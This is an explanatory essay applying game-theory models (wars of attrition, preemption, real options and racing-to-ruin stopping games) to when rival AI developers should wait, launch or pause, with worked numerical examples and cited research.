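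As the deadline approaches, concessions stop for a while. If the remaining developers with poor tests have become doubtful enough, they then give in at the last moment, and a longer deadline would only have added delay. If they are still confident, they hold out to the end and leave the decision to the coin toss, and more time would have helped. Damiano and colleagues find that when some waiting is worthwhile, the best deadline is the shortest one by which every developer with a poor test gives in. But if both sides are very likely to have poor tests, learning the truth isn't worth the delay, and they should toss the coin immediately.

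A developer can also benefit from setting its own deadline. People tend to underestimate how much work a task involves and leave too much of it until just before it is due, and some accept a binding deadline to counter this. A company might likewise set a launch date, but its rivals have no reason to take the date seriously unless missing it would harm the company.

A penalty for missing an announced launch date can push a developer to launch before it has done worthwhile safety testing. Suppose developer B would lose 15 in penalties and cancelled orders if it launched late. Another month of testing would make it miss the date, but would also raise the expected value of the launch from 60 to 80, at a cost of 10. B would gain 10 by testing if it hadn't announced a date. The penalty turns that gain into a loss of 5, so B launches on time without the extra testing.

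A public date for giving up is worse for B. If B promises its investors that it will leave the market unless it makes a profit by month 15, A knows when B will have to quit, and B can expect to lose the contest on the first day. But B may have needed that promise to persuade the investors to fund it, which is the conflict Bolton and Scharfstein describe.

### Which limits of AI developers are real deadlines?

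A can win by outlasting B only if B faces a limit that it cannot extend, that comes before A's own, and that forces B to quit. Few limits on AI developers meet all three conditions.

A new funding round can extend a rival's deadline. Suppose everybody knows that developer B will run out of cash in six months unless its investors provide more, and its rival A is deciding whether to wait. Waiting costs A 60. If the investors refuse, A takes the prize of 100, and if they agree, A gives up with nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of new money is below 40%. That chance depends on things A also cares about, such as how good B's next model is. Investors are more likely to fund B when it has a strong product, so A should be most reluctant to wait in just the cases where it would most like B to be gone.

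If B plans to list its shares on a stock exchange, it can usually postpone the listing, and the approaching date gives it a reason to launch something impressive rather than leave the competition. But once listed, B would have to publish its accounts, which would let rivals work out how long its money would last. B could no longer pretend to have more money than it does, and if it is well funded, the accounts would prove this more convincingly than any announcement could. A successful listing also raises new money, so A might learn the size of B's fund just after B has added to it.

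Contracts come closer to setting real deadlines, because another party can enforce them. A reservation of computing time expires, a customer may be able to cancel if a model arrives late, and a lender can demand repayment. But that party may prefer to renegotiate. If B owes a lender 80 and selling B's assets would raise only 30, the lender gains by extending the loan if it expects to recover more than 30 by doing so. So even if A knows the exact date on the contract, it has to predict what the lender will do.

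Political deadlines are harder to move, since no developer can postpone an election and few could delay the start of a new law. But the same deadline usually applies to A as well, so A cannot use it to outlast B. If a law will restrict new models from a certain date, both developers have a reason to launch before then, even if their safety testing is unfinished. Waiting for B to launch and fail would help A only if the law still allowed A to launch afterwards.

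## Does waiting wear anyone down if computing power is not used up?

A rival with no firm deadline might still have to quit if waiting used up something it needed. AI developers need cash, skilled staff and, above all, computing power, or compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run their models. Whether waiting wears B down depends on which resource it relies on, because a prepaid allocation of computing time runs out with use but chips that B owns do not.

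| What B depends on | What a month of waiting does | Can A outlast B? |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar deadline | Brings the date a month closer | Yes, if the date binds only B |
| Cash | Pays the month's bills from a finite fund | Yes, unless someone refills the fund |
| Prepaid computing time that B cannot renew | Turns part of the stock into income | Yes, but B earns money until then |
| Installed chips | Uses up the month's hours and leaves the chips | No |

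Stańczak and Struski separate the first three cases, but installed chips behave like none of them.

### A stock that earns money while it shrinks

In a reverse war of attrition, a player benefits from waiting as long as its stock lasts. Stańczak and Struski's main example is two shops holding goods they bought before the wholesale price went up. Both will have to raise their prices eventually, but the first to do so loses its customers to the other. If each shop holds 1,200 units and sells 100 a month, its stock will last a year. If one shop raises its price immediately, the other sells 200 a month and runs out in six months. It earns more in the meantime, but it may have to turn customers away, and some of them won't come back.

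The paper mentions reserved AI computing time only as a possible application, but its game is easy to adapt to that case. Suppose A and B each sell an old model that runs on prepaid computing time, and each must replace it within 12 months. The old model earns each of them 10 a month. If B switches first, its old customers move to A, which then earns 20 a month. But A also takes a one-off loss of 60, because it has promised more service than its remaining hours can supply.

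Neither developer can settle on a fixed date. If A plans to switch before B, it can earn a little more by switching slightly later, as long as it is still first. If both plan to switch on the same day, each has a 50% chance of suffering the loss, and either could avoid it by switching a day earlier. They therefore choose their dates at random. In the only symmetric equilibrium, neither switches for the first 7.8 months. After that, B's chance of switching must exactly cancel what A gains by waiting. At first A gains 10 a month and stands to lose 60, so the chance is one in six a month. The chance rises later because B may already have switched, in which case A is earning 20 a month. The period in which they might switch lasts (60/10) × ln 2, or 4.2 months. If the loss were 100 instead of 60, this period would begin just after month 5.

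Each developer expects to make about 78 from its old model, whereas in the ordinary war of attrition it expected to make nothing. A's waiting also does little to exhaust B. While A waits, B's allocation shrinks at the normal pace and B earns money from it. The allocation shrinks fastest after A has switched, because B then serves A's old customers as well, so A would do better to switch if it wanted to use up B's computing time.

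This equilibrium requires both developers to stick to the dates they chose. Once B has switched, A has already suffered the loss and might prefer to keep earning 20 a month. Stańczak and Struski acknowledge that their result may not hold if players can change their dates for free. Changing dates may be expensive for a shop that has booked an advertising campaign, but AI developers often move their launch dates.

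### Chips that are still there next month

Waiting isn't free for a developer that owns its chips. It can use them to serve customers or rent them out, but it can never recover the hours they sit idle. Whether it uses its chips or leaves them idle has no effect on B's chips.

A's delay may make computing cheaper for B. *The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper, models two laboratories that share a fixed amount of computing capacity with ordinary users. The users spend a fixed sum, so the rental price is that sum divided by the capacity the laboratories leave over. Suppose total capacity is 100, users spend 60, and A and B each train on 20. The price is 60/60 = 1. If A stops training, the price falls to 60/80 = 0.75, and B's bill for the same training falls from 20 to 15. The effect would be smaller if A used its chips for other work, or if owners built fewer data centres in response to the lower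 price.

An export control, which limits the chips a country's companies can buy, slows B without wearing it down, so the control helps A only if A uses the time it gains. Suppose a training run needs 240 units of compute. A gets 100 units a month, while the control holds B to 20, so A needs 2.4 months and B needs 12. If A waits a year for the control to wear B down, B finishes its run. If the control loosens after six months and B then gets 40 units a month, B finishes in nine months.

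B's capacity will probably grow during the wait, too. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A short delay by A can hardly change this, because work on much of the capacity began years earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory.

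Chips do age, but slowly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, new chips in three years will do the work of today's $100 chip for $41. The old chip will still do as much work as before, and developers have kept using older chips. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a type of chip 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing it got for its money. The data predate the current building boom, so they may not describe today's largest developers.

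In a company's accounts, depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over several years. This lowers reported profit, but no cash leaves the company, because it already paid for the chip. Ageing is more dangerous if B has borrowed. If B owes 80 on chips that cost 100 and has repaid nothing after a year, the chips are worth about 74 and no longer cover the loan. B could then lose chips that still work, but only because it had run short of cash.

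### Cash runs down, but faster in a race

In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is how much more a company spends than it takes in. The figures came from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), relying on another outlet's account of the same reporting, adds that OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September.

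At $40 billion a year, $100 billion would last two and a half years, though it might run out a little sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, mentions a July presentation in which OpenAI put its total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. If the first two years account for $85 billion of that, the other three will average $64 billion, and the money will run out during 2028 unless investors provide more.

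A company can also replenish cash reserves this large quickly. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November by listing its shares, according to Dina, so a rival that had spent two years waiting for Anthropic to run short of money would have waited in vain. OpenAI was having more trouble raising money. It had cut its planned funding round to $20 billion, about half a year of cash burn at the 2027 rate, and had given investors extra time to decide. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic. If either company could outlast the other, it would be Anthropic, but it would probably have to wait until 2028 and hope that nobody rescued OpenAI before then.

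Slowing down wouldn't bring that date closer. Fakti.bg attributes the jump in OpenAI's spending to computing infrastructure, new technology and stiffer competition. If a rival slows down, OpenAI can slow down too. In the rental example, suppose B has a fund of 150 and no other costs or income. The fund lasts seven and a half months if A keeps training and B pays 20 a month, but ten months if A stops and B's bill falls to 15. A would drain B's cash faster by racing, though A would also spend more of its own.

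Contracts for computing time can make waiting more expensive for one developer than for the other. A developer that must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it saves nothing on that contract by pausing. If A has promised 10 a month for capacity that B can now rent for 7, A loses more by leaving it idle than B would. Prices may be moving that way. In December, The Information also ran a headline about unsold servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, the developer with the fewest long contracts will find it easiest to wait.

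### How long should A wait for better chips and methods?

A might have a good reason to wait even if B never runs out of anything, because its own training job could go faster later. Let D be the number of months the job would take with today's chips and methods, on a fixed monthly budget. Let g be the monthly growth rate of effective compute per dollar, which counts both better chips and training methods that need less computing. If A waits T months and then trains with whatever is available on that date, it finishes after

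T + D × e^(−gT)

months. Each extra month of waiting postpones the start by a month but also shortens the job. The two effects balance at the best waiting time, which is

T = ln(gD)/g.

If D is less than 1/g, the job shrinks by less than a month for each month of waiting, so A should start at once.

Suppose effective compute per dollar triples every year. Then g is 0.0916 a month and 1/g is about 10.9 months. A job that would take 24 months if A started now finishes soonest if A waits 8.6 months. The job then takes 10.9 months, so it ends after 19.5 months, four and a half months sooner. A could wait 20 months and still finish no later than if it started now. A 12-month job finishes soonest if A waits one month, but waiting saves only a day or two.

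This calculation began as something of a joke. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers astronomers who need to run a long simulation and can buy only one computer. Computing power per dollar was then doubling every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. If the simulation would take 41 months, the astronomers should wait a year before buying the computer, and they would then finish about three months earlier than if they had started immediately. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the formula but warns that Moore's law, the name for this steady doubling, is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

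*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) asks when a developer should buy its chips if it wants to do as much computing as possible by a fixed date. Buying earlier gives it more time to use the chips, but the chips are worse. The best run again lasts 1/g, so any longer run will lose to one that started later. The paper puts this limit at about three and a half years if only chips improve, 1.2 years if methods improve too, and about six and a half months if budgets also grow, because a developer that waits then has more money to spend. With Epoch AI's more recent estimates of a threefold yearly gain from better methods and a 1.35-fold gain from better chips, the limit is 8.6 months. The gain from methods could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold, so the limit could be anywhere from about six to fourteen months.

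Most training runs are shorter than this. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of Epoch's staff said recent large runs took up to 90 days. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced, would make a three-month run finish about a month later, even if chips and methods kept improving at these rates. A developer that delays such a run needs some other reason. When a run is long enough to justify waiting, B can make the same calculation. If both developers have access to the same chips and methods, both should start on the same day, and neither gains on the other.

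The formula also assumes that progress does not depend on what A does. But better methods come from research, and some of that research is A's own. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and found that each further improvement of 1% cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If A delays its run but keeps its researchers working, it may still benefit from waiting. If their research stops too and A cannot copy anyone else's methods, only the chips improve. In that case 1/g rises to 40 months, and A should start the 24-month job today. The threefold rate is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims of exponential gains in training efficiency, although its author admits to being far from an expert.

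A also has no reason to wait if it can upgrade during the run. If A started the 24-month job now and adopted every improvement as it appeared, it would finish in ln(1 + gD)/g, or 12.7 months, almost seven months sooner than with the best wait. Real developers can do this only in part. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that the training method may be largely fixed from the start. In 2026, they added an analysis of this mixed case, which uses the older growth rates and gives a limit of 10.2 months.

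Developers don't seem to time their runs this way. New chips come out every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually brings nothing better. A developer can also keep using its chips after a run ends, so it loses less by buying them late than the 2022 model implies. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports that researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, said they give little thought to delaying a run for better hardware. Epoch's staff agree in their comment that developers mostly weigh further improvement during training against the attention and customers they would lose by releasing late. The limit still seems useful as an upper bound, since the longest run in the data lasted six months.

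### Does a pause store up a jump in progress?

If chips keep improving and accumulating while developers pause, progress might speed up suddenly when they resume. Critics of a pause argue that this potential for sudden progress, known as an overhang, could make AI more dangerous in the end. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large when the ban ended.

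The same post looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies and found hardly any. Land speed records showed something similar, but it didn't last. A reader of the version published by the research group AI Impacts gave a good reason not to rely on this history. Most technologies advance only as fast as research on them does, so a pause leaves nothing to catch up with, but AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not AI developers pause. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes will progress at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause, and answers "somewhere in the middle".

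A scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate how much of a pause a laboratory recovers if its compute keeps growing. In the scenario, AI systems have just learned to automate the programming behind AI research, and at full speed a laboratory needs another 18 months to build systems better than the top human experts. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. If the laboratory paused for the first 12 months and gained no extra compute, it would finish in month 30. With the extra compute, it would finish just after month 23, recovering almost seven of the 12 months. If compute instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figure, it would recover more than five.

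Faster progress after the pause can make AI development safer or more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises. A laboratory that catches up quickly spends less time operating its most dangerous models. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the laboratory spends the pause operating an already dangerous model. He took the 75% from another group's worked example, and it isn't an estimate of the real risk.

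Catching up lowers the risk only if moving faster does not make each step much more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, running models and advancing to stronger ones contribute equally to the danger at full speed, so the benefit of the early pause disappears if moving faster makes the steps about 25% more dangerous in total. That seems quite possible, since the laboratory takes the same steps in 11 months instead of 18 and has less time to test each model. Instead of catching up, the laboratory could wait a year and then follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, using the rest for safety research or customers, but it would be reluctant to do this with a rival close behind.

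The build-up of compute also matters to the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that both pause, with the follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it has far more compute, even though neither side has advanced. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. In this example, the countries can no longer sustain the agreement after about 19 months unless they find cheaper ways to monitor each other or commit to safety research that each can verify.

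Some supporters of a pause reply that it should also cover the growth of computing power. Both of Gan's models treat that growth as fixed, but a long pause might slow it even without a rule, because developers who aren't training new models have less reason to order chips. Fewer chips would mean a smaller jump after the pause. Buying fewer chips would also put a developer that paused alone at a greater disadvantage, since A can make up lost months only if it keeps buying chips while it waits, paying for them out of its cash.

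## When does the fear of being beaten make waiting a mistake?

Better chips and safer methods are worth waiting for only if the prize is still there afterwards. Suppose A and B could each launch a new kind of model, and whichever launches first, at month t, earns

20 + 10t − 0.5t².

Waiting improves the product at first, but eventually customers start finding other ways to do the job. The second developer follows with its own product and earns 52, no matter when the first one launches. Without a rival, A would launch at month 10 and earn 70.

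With a rival, A can't safely wait that long. If B expects A to launch at month 10, B can launch a day earlier and earn almost 70, leaving A with 52. A would then want to launch a day before B, and the date keeps moving earlier until month 4, when the first developer earns 20 + 40 − 8 = 52, the same as the second. Before then, each would rather let the other go first. So one of them launches at month 4, six months before the best date.

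Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that the threat of preemption equalises the payoffs of two firms, but not always those of three or more. They also find that two firms may both adopt a technology late if the gain from moving first is small enough.

In the example, everything depends on what the second developer gets:

| Second developer's payoff | First launch | What each developer earns |
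|---|---|---|
| 20 | Immediately | 20 |
| 52 | Month 4 | 52 |
| 68 | Month 8 | 68 |
| 80 | After month 10, half the time before month 13 | 70 on average |

When the loser's payoff is above 70, the game becomes a war of attrition, because each developer would rather go second whatever the date. Neither launches before month 10, and after that they launch at random times. At month 12, for example, the payoff from going first is 68 and falling by 2 a month, and the payoff from going second is 12 higher, so each developer launches at a hazard rate of 2/12, or about 17% a month. When the loser's payoff is below 70, raising it delays the launch and makes both developers better off.

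### Waiting for news

So far, A and B have known what a launch would earn. Uncertainty gives a developer another reason to wait, and *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is a standard reference on the subject. Suppose A can spend 40 on training a model that will turn out to be worth either 90 or 10, with equal probability. A will learn which in a year. Training now brings an expected profit of 10. If A waits, it can choose to train only if the model will be worth 90, which brings an expected profit of 0.5 × 50 = 25, ignoring interest. The extra 15 is the *option value* of waiting. It grows with uncertainty. If the two possible values were 100 and 0, the expected profit from waiting would rise to 30, while the expected profit from training now would still be 10.

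But B will hear the same news. If both wait and then train when the news is good, each has an even chance of taking the market. A can then expect only 0.5 × (45 − 40) = 2.5, so it would do better to train now if that secures the market. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000; journal version 2002) starts from the extreme version of this problem, in which the first firm to invest takes everything. Two equal firms will then invest as soon as they can make any profit at all, and the option value disappears.

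### When nobody wants to start the race

In Weeds's model, the first firm to invest gains only a head start. Two firms can each pay for a research project, and the first to make the discovery wins a patent. The value of the patent changes at random, and nobody knows how long the discovery will take.

Suppose a project costs 10 and has a hazard rate of discovery of 20% a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has no trend. Because the discovery takes time, a patent worth 12 today only just justifies the cost. A lone firm should wait for more than that, since the value might fall after it has spent the money. It should multiply the break-even value by β/(β − 1), where

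β = ½ + ½√(1 + 8r/σ²),

r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the patent's value moves in a typical year. If volatility is 20%, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the patent is worth 24. If volatility is 58%, β is 1.2 and it should wait for 72.

Weeds's formulas give the following patent values at which firms start their projects:

| | Volatility 20% | Volatility 58% |
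|---|---|---|
| A lone firm | 24 | 72 |
| Two rivals, one trying to start first | 12.6, then 29.3 | 18.2, then 49.5 |
| Two rivals who both wait | Not an equilibrium | 132 |
| Two firms planning together | 24, then 176 | 76, then 297 |

At 20% volatility, competition destroys almost all the value of waiting, and the first firm starts just above the break-even point. Both firms would do better by waiting until the patent was worth 44 and then starting together, but neither can rely on the other to wait. When the patent is worth 20, for example, starting alone is worth 4.3 to a firm, while waiting to start together is worth 2.1.

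At 58%, the firms can keep to the plan to wait. When the patent is worth 40, starting alone is worth 10.6 and waiting is worth 11.9, partly because the firm that starts would get only a short head start and would set off an expensive race. Its start would lower the other firm's chance of winning, which is a reason for that firm to invest later. But it would also mean that the patent could be gone any day, so the other firm would have less reason to wait for its value to rise. In the volatile case the second effect is stronger, and the other firm joins when the patent is worth 49.5, whereas on its own it would have waited until 72.

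Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end. The firms wait too long even for their own good, since two firms planning together would start one project at 76 and hold the second back. When the waiting ends, both invest at the same time. Weeds finds that mutual waiting becomes more likely if volatility or the interest rate rises, or if discoveries come more slowly. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* also links high volatility to joint investment, but in its model the firms invest at the socially best date.

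Mutual waiting is fragile, though, even at 58% volatility. In another equilibrium, one firm starts at 18.2 only because it fears that the other will. Weeds sets this equilibrium aside because both firms prefer to wait, but that assumes a good deal of trust between competitors. The model also gives the early starter no lasting advantage. Weeds notes that firms would have a stronger reason to start first if research became more productive with experience. AI developers that use their own models to speed up their research may well be in this position.

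### What a rival's silence means

The firms in Weeds's model can see each other's projects, but an AI developer may not learn how far a rival has got until the rival launches something. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two players whose innovations improve in random steps that only their owners can see. Either player can end the game at any time, for instance by filing a patent, and it is better to be the player who ends it.

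If B needs several improvements before it can launch, then the longer it goes without launching, the more likely it is to have something nearly ready. Suppose it needs three, which come every six months on average. If B hasn't launched after six months, there is a 20% chance that it needs only one more. That chance is 40% after a year without a launch and 62% after two years. The chance that B launches in the following month rises from about 3% to 7% and then to 10%. In a war of attrition, B's staying power suggested instead that it had low costs or plenty of money.

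A therefore becomes willing to launch a weaker product as time passes, and B reasons the same way about A. In the equilibria that Hopenhayn and Squintani study, each player steadily lowers the standard it requires of its own innovation.

Secrecy still makes the players wait longer than they would if they could see each other's progress. If A could see that B was close to launching, A would launch first with a weaker product. B would anticipate this and launch even earlier, with an even weaker product. When progress is hidden, neither knows how close the other is, so the fear of being beaten builds more slowly. A leak about a rival's unfinished model could therefore lead a developer to launch sooner.

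This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can stop more easily if they see each other's decisions. But in their model, a firm can respond to a rival's stop by stopping too. In a preemption game, the first launch settles the contest, so there is nothing left to reciprocate. A may benefit from showing B that it has stopped work, but not from showing that it is nearly ready to launch.

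Competition can also affect what developers share. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can lead firms to hide intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall.

### How quality suffers

A developer that has made a breakthrough still has to decide how long to work on it. In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2015), Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti model two researchers who make breakthroughs in secret and choose when to disclose them. Whoever discloses second gets nothing.

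Suppose each month of testing adds 10 to the value of A's product, for up to 12 months. The second month doubles the value, but the tenth raises it by only a ninth. A should stop testing when the proportional gain from a little more time no longer exceeds the hazard rate of B launching first. If each developer makes breakthroughs at a rate of 10% a month, both test for 10 months and their products are worth 100. If that rate doubles, they test for five months and the products are worth 50. Developers who become better at finding ideas can therefore launch worse products. Becoming better at developing ideas has the opposite effect, because each extra month of work then gains more. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that, when researchers differ in ability, the better one lets ideas mature for longer.

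One example is Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a complete account of evolution but decided to publish a short sketch after receiving a paper from Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858.

More systematic evidence comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a database that scores how well scientists have worked out each protein's structure. They estimated how promising each project looked before it began, then compared projects near the top of the range with projects near the bottom. The more promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them over two months sooner, with quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

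The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible, even if promising proteins are also harder to study. Later work recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can often repair a rushed product too, but only after customers have started using it.

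### A race whose finishing date is fixed

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk, and if either country does it, both face the added danger.

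Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country keeping to the normal pace has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the added danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 16, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it lowers payoffs by more than 16, they can also settle on the normal pace. If being second were worth 60, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and restraint would become possible once the danger lowered payoffs by more than 8.

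In a version with many rounds, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round. Acceleration changes who is likely to be first but not when AGI arrives. Suppose the danger carries a penalty of 10, so a country that accelerates alone gains a net 6 when AGI arrives, but until then gets 2 less per round than it would at the normal pace. If both countries choose a pace at the start and keep to it, restraint is stable only if the chance of arrival is below 25% a round. Countries that think AGI is close will therefore find it harder to hold back.

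The model is a poor guide to how long anyone should wait because it assumes a fixed chance of AGI arriving. In it, AGI would not be delayed even if both countries slowed down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance might grow as research accumulates. They also leave out any advantage of being second, and say that including one could change the countries' choices.

### How much does the second AI developer get?

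In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) assumes that the second developer of AGI gets almost nothing, because the first would gain overwhelming military and economic power. If that is right, A and B are in the first row of the launch table, or worse off, and waiting would be a mistake for either of them. The paper's "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AGI at an expected loss, depends on both this assumption and a shared disaster.

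A short lead could have a similar effect if the follower had no way to overtake. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a patent race. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. An AI developer might leapfrog with a better training method, but this would be harder if the leader's models were already speeding up its research.

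Fast imitation makes being second more attractive. Suppose a new kind of model earns 10 a month for two years, and two developers split that income equally once both offer one. If developer A releases first and developer B takes three months to catch up, A earns 135 and B earns 105. But if A had to spend 70 on development and B could copy enough of the work to spend only 40, each makes a profit of 65. With the same development costs, going second would be more profitable than going first if B could catch up in one month, but less profitable if B needed six. Customers who stay with the first product they try would add to A's advantage.

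Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that followers do fairly well in ordinary model releases. How well they do also depends on how much they save by copying or cheaply buying what the leader has already worked out.

Developers might rush even if the second to launch did almost as well as the first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein find that scientists beaten to a discovery receive 21% fewer citations, so these races are far from winner-takes-all. In the launch example, a payoff 21% below 70 would be about 55, which would still move the first launch from month 10 to between months 4 and 5.

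A developer loses out if it wrongly believes that the winner takes all. Suppose the second developer to launch would earn 52, but A thinks it would earn nothing and assumes B thinks so too. A then launches immediately and earns 20, while B is happy to go second and earns 52.

A developer might reasonably be unsure which kind of race it is in. Suppose the second developer would earn 80 after an ordinary launch but nothing if the new model gave its owner lasting dominance. If the first developer's payoffs stay the same, a one-in-eight chance of dominance lowers the second's expected payoff to 70, the level at which the war of attrition ends. A one-in-four chance lowers it to 60, and the first launch then comes between months 5 and 6.

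## Would rivals stop if the technology threatened them all?

A developer that fears being beaten has a reason to launch early, but also a reason to hold back if advancing could destroy its business. Fudenberg and Koh study this conflict in *Racing to Ruin*, where two equally fast firms each choose when to stop for good and profit from the technology they have. The risk of a shared disaster depends on the leading firm's progress and disappears only once both firms have stopped.

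Each step forward raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts them all at risk. If another month of progress would permanently raise profits by 5% and carries a 3% chance of disaster, the firm should continue, but if the chance is 6%, it should stop. A patient firm and an impatient one would make the same choice, because the gain and the danger apply to the same future profits.

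### How far two firms would go

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is its share of the market multiplied by a value that grows with its own technology. The unit of time is arbitrary, so let it be a year. The value grows by 30% with each year of progress, and a firm that is a year ahead of its rival has 73% of the market. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. (All these rates compound continuously.)

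While the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80% a year. Of this, 30 points come from the growing value and 50 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard reaches 80% a year after

ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.5 years.

The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay frozen at the current level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the technology any further, provided that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The assumption is too optimistic while the rival is still advancing, because the rival would win back the customers it had lost. If advancing isn't worth the danger even on this assumption, it can't be worth it at all.

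Now suppose A stops at 3.5 years. With its rival frozen, B would risk more by advancing than it would gain, so B stops too. A therefore knows that it can end the danger for both firms by stopping. The same argument works with more than two firms.

An earlier stop wouldn't have this effect. If A stopped after two years, B would carry on to 2.8 years and end up with 69% of the market. A would lose customers without ending the danger, so it prefers to keep going. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these numbers, both firms continue to the upper bound.

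The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. That firm would soon have most of the market and little left to gain from advancing, so it would stop after 1.9 years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm to stop will go at least that far.

The upper bound is far from safe in this example:

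| Who decides when to stop | Progress ends after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms that can agree on a common stopping point | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never left the start | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Two competing firms | 3.5 years | 78% |

If two firms could bind themselves to stop at the same point, neither would get ahead, so they would ignore the prospect of taking each other's customers. They would stop when the hazard reached 30% a year, the rate at which the value grows.

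Competing firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous at the start. If the hazard started at 40% a year instead of 20%, the upper bound on their stopping time would be 1.7 years, and the chance of disaster by then would fall to 63%. If it started at 5%, the upper bound would be 6.9 years and the chance would rise to 85%. A technology that looks safer at first can therefore be more likely to end in disaster, because the firms take longer to reach the hazard at which they stop, which is 80% a year in each case.

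### When news of a stop travels slowly

In practice, A might take months to learn that B had stopped, whether from an outside evaluator, a legally required report or a departing employee. Until then, B would lose ground to A, and A's progress would prolong the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh isolate this problem with a simpler example. Advancing raises a firm's profit by 50% a year, and its rival's advance lowers it by 25% a year. The hazard is constant at 100% a year, so a race lasts one year on average before disaster. With future profits discounted at 10% a year and news of a stop taking a year on average to arrive, the outcomes are worth the following to A:

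| What happens | Value in years of A's current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| B has stopped, and A races on until it hears | 6.9 |
| A stops first, and B stops when it hears | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| A stops, and B never does | 0.7 |

If news took more than 15 years on average to arrive, a firm would gain nothing by stopping first, and racing until disaster would be an equilibrium. The limit is this long only because the race is so dangerous. At a lower hazard of 60% a year, it would be seven years.

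When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first. But each firm gets a higher payoff from stopping second (6.9) than first (4.7), so they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop. Faster news reduces the advantage of stopping second, while each extra day of racing harms both firms as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh find that, once detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper bound by an amount of the same order as the average delay in the news.

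### When a rival may never stop

The firms might also doubt each other's rationality, so Fudenberg and Koh add to the same example a type of firm that never stops, like the type that never quits in the war of attrition. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

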